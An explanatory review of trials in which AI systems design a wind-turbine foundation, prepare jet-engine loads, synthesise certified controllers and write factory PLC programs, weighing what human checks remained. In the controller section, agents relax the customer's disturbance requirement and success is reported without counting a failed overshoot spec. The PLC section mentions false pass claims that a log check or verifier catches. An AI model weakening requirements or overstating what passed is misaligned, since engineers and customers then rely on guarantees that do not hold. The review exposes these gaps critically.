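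A structure's use can change long after its engineers have left. EN 1990 mentions load management, which means controlling the load on a structure instead of only designing for it. If a tenant fills an office floor with paper archives, for example, strain gauges on the beams could trigger an alarm. The alarm helps only if the owner has kept the load limit on record and somebody has the authority to make the tenant move the paper.

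## Trials of AI design for structures, machines and control systems

In August 2026 a group led from Zhejiang University in China reported in *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* that an AI system called The AI Engineer had designed a floating foundation for a 20-megawatt wind turbine, and that the China Classification Society (CCS) had approved the concept. A classification society writes technical rules for ships and offshore structures, and can check a design against the wind and waves that engineers agree it must withstand.

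### A foundation for a 20-megawatt turbine

The researchers compared their design with TuQiang, a 20-megawatt demonstration foundation that more than 200 researchers and engineers had spent two years developing. The AI Engineer goes through these steps:

1. A language model turns the owner's requirements, the sea conditions at the site and the society's rules into a structured specification.
2. An optimisation program looks for the stiffest layout that a given amount of steel allows. It removes material where the stress is low and puts it back where the stress is high, and a structural solver recalculates the forces as the layout changes.
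3. Software scales the layout to the turbine. The vertical dimensions stay the same, and the horizontal ones grow roughly with the square root of the turbine's power, so four times the power means about twice the width. The software then adjusts the width to save steel while keeping the platform's tilt under full thrust to 5 degrees or less.
4. A second optimisation program trims the diameters and wall thicknesses of the columns and braces, within limits on tilt, strength, vibration and fatigue. A simulation of wind, waves and turbine control tests the foundation in normal operation and in extreme seas.
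5. The system produces drawings and a report, and an automatic reviewer scores the design.

The language model chooses which program to run next and can call only approved ones. It doesn't calculate any forces. When a program fails, the model picks from a fixed set of remedies, such as taking smaller load steps if a solver can't reach an answer.

The design needs 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, 8.1% less than TuQiang's 278. The whole foundation needs about 5,110 tonnes instead of 5,560. The estimated cost per kilowatt is also 8.1% lower.

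The trial was a limited comparison between AI and people. TuQiang's chief scientist and chief engineer took part in the AI project, so the researchers knew the design they wanted to beat very well. They also spent about three person-months setting up the tools and the reviewer. The new design is still a concept, and the saving would disappear if detailed design added 9% to its steel.

### How the automatic reviewer scores a design

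The reviewer scores each design out of 100 on capacity, steel use, cost, ease of construction and fatigue life. Its scoring scales come from 11 real floating wind projects, including TuQiang. It runs no simulations, so a review takes two to five minutes. The system stops searching when the weighted total reaches 85, no single score is below 60, and the solvers report no broken limits. The design that went to CCS scored 91.

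The researchers call the threshold of 85 "a faithful predictor of professional regulatory judgment". To support this, they scored the 11 projects again using the published rules of another classification society, DNV. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.717, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. That is fairly good agreement, but with only 11 projects the true correlation could be from about 0.2 to 0.9. The researchers also produced both sets of scores themselves.

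They also point out that CCS approved the one design they submitted, but it would have done the same if it approved every competent concept regardless of score. To test the prediction, they would have to submit low-scoring designs too and see whether CCS rejects them more often.

The choice of threshold also counts against the claim, because it is the 90th percentile of scores among reference projects that had already passed regulatory review. About nine in ten approved projects therefore scored below it, and a design with a score of 70 may be just as certifiable.

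The weights favour qualities that a classification society doesn't judge, since steel use and cost make up 55% of the total. Two invented designs show the effect:

| Quality | Weight | Light design | Heavy design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 0.15 | 100 | 100 |
| Steel use | 0.30 | 100 | 70 |
| Cost | 0.25 | 100 | 70 |
| Ease of construction | 0.15 | 70 | 100 |
| Fatigue life | 0.15 | 60 | 100 |
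| Total | | 89.5 | 83.5 |

The light design passes with the lowest fatigue score the reviewer allows, while the heavy one fails despite full marks for fatigue life. A classification society might well prefer the heavy design, because such societies check safety, not cost.

The score is a reasonable way to choose among designs that have already passed the solvers' checks. The approval probably depended more on those checks than on the score, because CCS asked about stability, strength, fatigue and moorings, and only fatigue counts towards the score.

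### What the classification society approved

The researchers sent drawings, stability and strength calculations, motion analyses and the mooring design to CCS. A panel of experts asked three rounds of questions, the first on the overall concept and its stability, the second on strength and fatigue, and the third on the moorings and extreme conditions. The researchers replied with further analyses and revised the design before CCS issued the certificate. Because the system had logged every calculation, the researchers could trace each question to the step that produced the figure in doubt.

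The approved design therefore differs slightly from the one the automatic reviewer passed. The experts also suggested improvements, so some of the revisions may not have corrected errors. If any did, the experts caught mistakes that the solvers and the automatic reviewer missed. A list of the revisions, sorted into corrections and improvements, would be some of the best evidence available on what human review adds to an AI design.

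CCS granted an Approval in Principle, which means that a classification society considers a concept feasible and in line with its rules. It doesn't authorize construction, and detailed design still has to follow. Developers collect these approvals as an early milestone. Samsung Heavy Industries obtained approvals for its SnapWind Float foundation from Bureau Veritas (2025) and ABS (2025), announced within a month of each other.

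A design can need much more work after approval in principle, as did a floating wind foundation from the Chinese manufacturer Dongfang Electric. Xinhua's *东方电气17兆瓦漂浮式风电浮体设计通过权威认证* (2026), an article credited to the company's research institute, reports that CCS approved the 17-megawatt concept in principle in September 2024 and confirmed the detailed design around the start of August 2026, after several more rounds of optimisation. The second review also covered the power cable, the mechanical and electrical equipment, fire protection and lifesaving. The article shows the foundation in a basin test with wind, waves and currents.

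The AI Engineer cannot arrange wave-basin tests and produces no weld maps, inspection schedules or plans for lifting the parts in the yard, so it leaves this work to people. Its prompts give it only approximate fabrication limits. Fatigue cracks often start at welds, so the calculated fatigue life depends on details that nobody has designed yet. Another run could also produce a different foundation, because the language model's decisions vary. The researchers recommend several runs with frozen tool versions before any regulatory submission.

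### Preparing loads for a jet engine part

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues gave the agent in their DUCTILE trial, published in March 2026, a much narrower job. The trial used a structural part that GKN Aerospace makes for jet engines, where it sits behind the turbine. In the test case, a neighbouring component has changed, so the engine's manufacturer has sent new loads. The part's shape, the computer model and the analysis method stay the same. The agent must turn the loads into input files for the strength analysis, following GKN's written procedure.

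The new data differed from the old in four ways:

- The file format was one that the company's program couldn't read.
- The points where the loads act had new names, "left" and "right" instead of "port" and "starboard".
- The units were imperial instead of metric.
- The manufacturer had asked, separately from the data, for 4% to be added to all forces in one direction.

A wrong format or name would stop the software, so someone would notice it. A script that ignored the units or the 4% would run to the end and give wrong forces. An engineer who compared the new loads with the old ones would probably see a units mistake, because it changes a force more than fourfold. A missing 4% looks normal, but it could make a part at 102% of its permitted stress appear to be at 98%.

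Two engineers tried the agent. One approved its seven-step plan, let it finish, and inspected the script and output files. The other, who had no experience with agents, asked for one step at a time and checked each result before going on. Both got the same correct files. The researchers then ran the agent ten more times without changing anything, and all ten runs were correct. A company expert had independently checked the reference results and also reviewed the ten runs by hand.

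Ten correct runs out of ten show only that the success rate is at least 74%, at 95% confidence. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues calculate that showing a 90% success rate takes 29 consecutive passes and showing 99% takes 299, using levels borrowed from aerospace materials qualification. They recommend at least ten runs before deployment, and more for critical tasks. Ten runs would be far too few if nobody checked the output, but in DUCTILE an engineer remains responsible for every result. All ten runs also had the same four changes in the data, so they show little about how the agent would handle other changes.

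While preparing the trial, the researchers found that the company's written procedure left out steps that experienced engineers took from habit, and these had to be added. An agent following the written procedure will skip any step missing from it, and a checker using the same procedure won't notice the omission, but an experienced engineer might.

The trial used Claude Opus 4.6, which newer versions have since replaced, and covered only text and data, not geometry or meshing. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues expect resistance to using such agents in certification work, and argue that people should judge the agents by repeated tests instead of demanding the fixed logic of older automation.

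### Controllers with a mathematical certificate

A controller measures a machine's behaviour and adjusts how strongly to correct it. Engineers usually design one from a mathematical model of the machine (the "plant"). For some kinds of controller, an optimisation program can find the settings and prove that they work for the model.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers*, built a group of AI agents that goes from a written requirement to such a controller. One agent turns the requirement into numbers. Another sets up the optimisation problem and passes it to a conventional solver. A third tests the result in 50 simulated runs, and a fourth revises the numbers if something falls short. The last one writes the controller's code. The plant model has the form

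dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Ew

where x is the state of the machine, u the controller's push, w an outside disturbance such as a gust, and A, B and E are fixed tables of numbers. The controller is u = Kx, and the solver looks for K. If it succeeds, it proves that the machine settles down by itself. It also proves that the unwanted movement, measured over time, stays below a limit γ times the size of the disturbance, whatever form the disturbance takes.

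Li and colleagues tried the system on 14 standard test plants, including simplified models of aircraft, helicopters and reactors. It found a stable controller for all 14, while a single run of the same optimisation without the agents' revisions succeeded on 71%.

One of the 14 plants received a certified controller that failed a high-priority requirement. Overshoot, which is how far the machine swings past its target, had to be less than 10%. The first controller overshot by 93.9% and the sixth by 34.2%. The sixth had a valid certificate and a settling time of 15.9 seconds, just inside the 16 requested. According to the language model's output, this type of optimisation can't limit overshoot, and the advice was to accept the design or change the method. This was sensible, but it only helps if someone reads it. Li and colleagues report that all 14 plants met their specifications within six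 rounds, because they count only the specifications the solver enforces, and these don't include overshoot.

The agents can also change the requirement that the certificate covers. If the solver finds no solution, the revising agent has instructions to relax the disturbance limit by 20 to 30%. The proof is then correct for a weaker requirement than the customer wrote. The agent that reads the requirement takes "fast" to mean settling in two to three seconds, which might suit a robot arm but not a chemical reactor that takes an hour to warm up. An engineer should therefore compare the final numbers with the original request.

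Even with the right numbers, a certificate holds only for the plant behaviour it assumes. Suppose a machine drifts away from its target at a speed of a times its distance x from the target, and the controller pushes it back with a strength of k times x:

dx/dt = ax − kx

With a = 2 and k = 3, the distance x shrinks, and stability is easy to prove. If the real machine has a = 3.5, x grows by 0.5x per second and the machine is unstable. The proof is correct, but it covers a machine with a = 2. A controller with k = 5 would work for every a below 5, so engineers can certify a controller for a range of machine behaviour. Someone has to supply that range from measurements, as in the reliability calculation for a beam.

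Physical limits cause the same problem. Suppose a is 2 after all, but the motor can push with a strength of at most 6. At a distance of 4, the machine drifts away at a speed of 8, so the motor can't bring it back, although it should according to the formula.

Li and colleagues' certificates assume a single linear model for each plant, with no uncertainty in its numbers and no limits on the motors. Their 50 simulated runs use the same model, so they can't reveal errors in it. The controllers also need a measurement or good estimate of the machine's full state. Li and colleagues list uncertain plants, motor limits and hardware tests as future work.

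### Programs for factory controllers

Most factory equipment runs on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged computers that repeatedly read the sensors, run a program and set the valves and motors. Engineers write these programs from prose descriptions of the plant. In *Spec2Control*, Koziolek, Braun and colleagues (2025) tested a system from the automation company ABB that turns such descriptions into control diagrams. In one description, acid may flow into a reactor only while the level in the reactor is between 20% and 90%. The system has to connect the level sensor to the controller so that the flow stops outside those limits.

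The system worked without human help on 65 sections of ten plant descriptions and got 98.6% of the main control connections right. It set 168 of 173 alarm limits correctly, and in the other five cases it missed a limit or made up a value. The 98.6% excludes the "glue logic" that links the main parts, such as Boolean conditions and timers, because there are many valid ways to write it. Interlocks like the one on the acid reactor depend on this logic. Koziolek and colleagues found that the language model generally expressed the interlocks correctly. For some safety features, however, the set of ready-made blocks was too limited, and the model invented its own logic or left the feature out.

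They estimate that an engineer needs 86 to 128 minutes to draw a section by hand and about 5 minutes to tidy up an AI version, a labour saving of 94 to 96%. This leaves out the time an engineer needs to check that the diagram does what the plant requires, which they put at a median of 42.8 minutes per section. Leaving it out is defensible because checking is needed with or without AI, but a project would notice a smaller saving. With 43 minutes of checking added to both times, the saving is 63 to 72%, and checking takes up most of the time that is left.

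*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the same 65 sections into programming tasks and ran the resulting programs. The system, built for the appliance maker Midea and its robot company KUKA, compiles each program, feeds it simulated sensor values and repairs what fails. Any edit cancels the earlier test results, so the agent can't rely on them to deliver a new version. The software also checks each claimed pass against the logs, a useful safeguard given the false passes that Yoshioka's verifier caught.

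On average, 89.4% of the programs written by seven language models compiled within their projects. Their outputs matched those of a hidden reference program only 52.2% of the time, counting programs that didn't run as complete failures. The best model reached 65.4%. The comparison requires an exact match at every sampled moment, so it probably penalises some programs that would have worked, but a program that compiles and looks right can still behave wrongly.

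In one of the refinery tasks, for example, the program had to use a setpoint of 500 when the flow was low and 2,500 when a sensor failed, with the sensor fault taking priority. The agent's first version compiled but used 2,500 in both cases. A test that forced a low flow exposed the error, and the agent corrected it.

Tu and colleagues broke down the remaining errors for one of the models. Wrong values in normal operation made up 7.1% of all checks, and wrong values when an input went outside its limits made up 17.3%. The second figure may be higher only because there were more tests of that kind, but mistakes are most likely to hurt someone in those conditions. The score did not include the alarm outputs.

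A formal proof could cover conditions that no test tries, but proof tools cannot handle every program. Tu and colleagues examined 32 programs with timers, which wait a set time before acting and are common in factory programs. The proof tool could not decide any of the 174 properties required of these programs. Reference answers also need checking. PLC engineers found faulty grading rules in 43 of the 117 programming tasks in an existing set before the researchers could use it.

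The company's internal project reports show an average saving of 45% in PLC development time. This figure is self-reported but believable, and it is lower than ABB's estimate. Engineers still lead commissioning, the stage in which they start up and test the real plant.

A third system, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, keeps the engineer involved at every step. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes an assistant with four levels of access: giving advice, writing code, compiling it, and loading it onto the controller. The assistant moves to the next level only when the engineer asks. Kersting and Benndorf used it on a small sorting machine that pushes chrome, red and black discs into boxes.

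Although the assistant had the full list of signals and their labels, the researchers also had to explain where the disc magazines stood, which way the belt ran and in what order the pushers came. A person standing next to the machine would see all this at once. In their example, the engineer loads the program straight after it compiles, without simulating it. That is fine for metal discs, where a mistake puts a disc in the wrong box. On a press or a reactor, the engineer's confirmation would give little assurance without a test of the program's behaviour.

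### Who checked, and what was left

| Trial | Ran without people | Checks from outside the system | Left for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* | Concept design, from requirement to drawings | Classification society's experts | Detailed design, wave tests, fabrication, installation |
| Pradas-Gómez and colleagues | Reading the data, writing and running the script | Expert's reference result, engineer's review | Strength analysis, certification |
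| Li and colleagues | Everything from requirement to code | None beyond the solver's proof | Errors in the plant model, motor limits, hardware tests |
| Koziolek and colleagues | Diagrams from text | Diagrams that experts had reviewed | Checking the logic, testing, deployment |
| Tu and colleagues | Writing, testing and repairing programs | Hidden reference programs | Tests on the real plant |
| Kersting and Benndorf | Writing code on request | Compiler, engineer at each step | Measured evaluation, larger plants |

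Only the foundation design went to an independent organisation for review, and that review led to changes. Li and colleagues' trial had the least human involvement and the weakest outside check, because the solver and the simulations used the same plant model. The code-check experiment on beams and frames had a similar weakness, since the same checker guided and scored the designs. None of the trials went from a requirement to a structure or machine in service without human review.

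Engineers can correct a PLC program in a few minutes during commissioning, unlike a welded 5,000-tonne foundation. But commissioning mostly exposes errors in normal operation and is a much weaker check on how the program responds to faults. For example, it would be dangerous to overfill an acid reactor to test whether the interlock closes the valve. Engineers can force the same condition in a simulator, as Tu and colleagues' system does, but someone has to decide which faults to try. Koziolek and colleagues based their review times on about a minute per connection, for an engineer who reads the whole diagram. For a reactor, the engineer would probably make better use of the same 43 minutes by choosing the most important faults and simulating each one.
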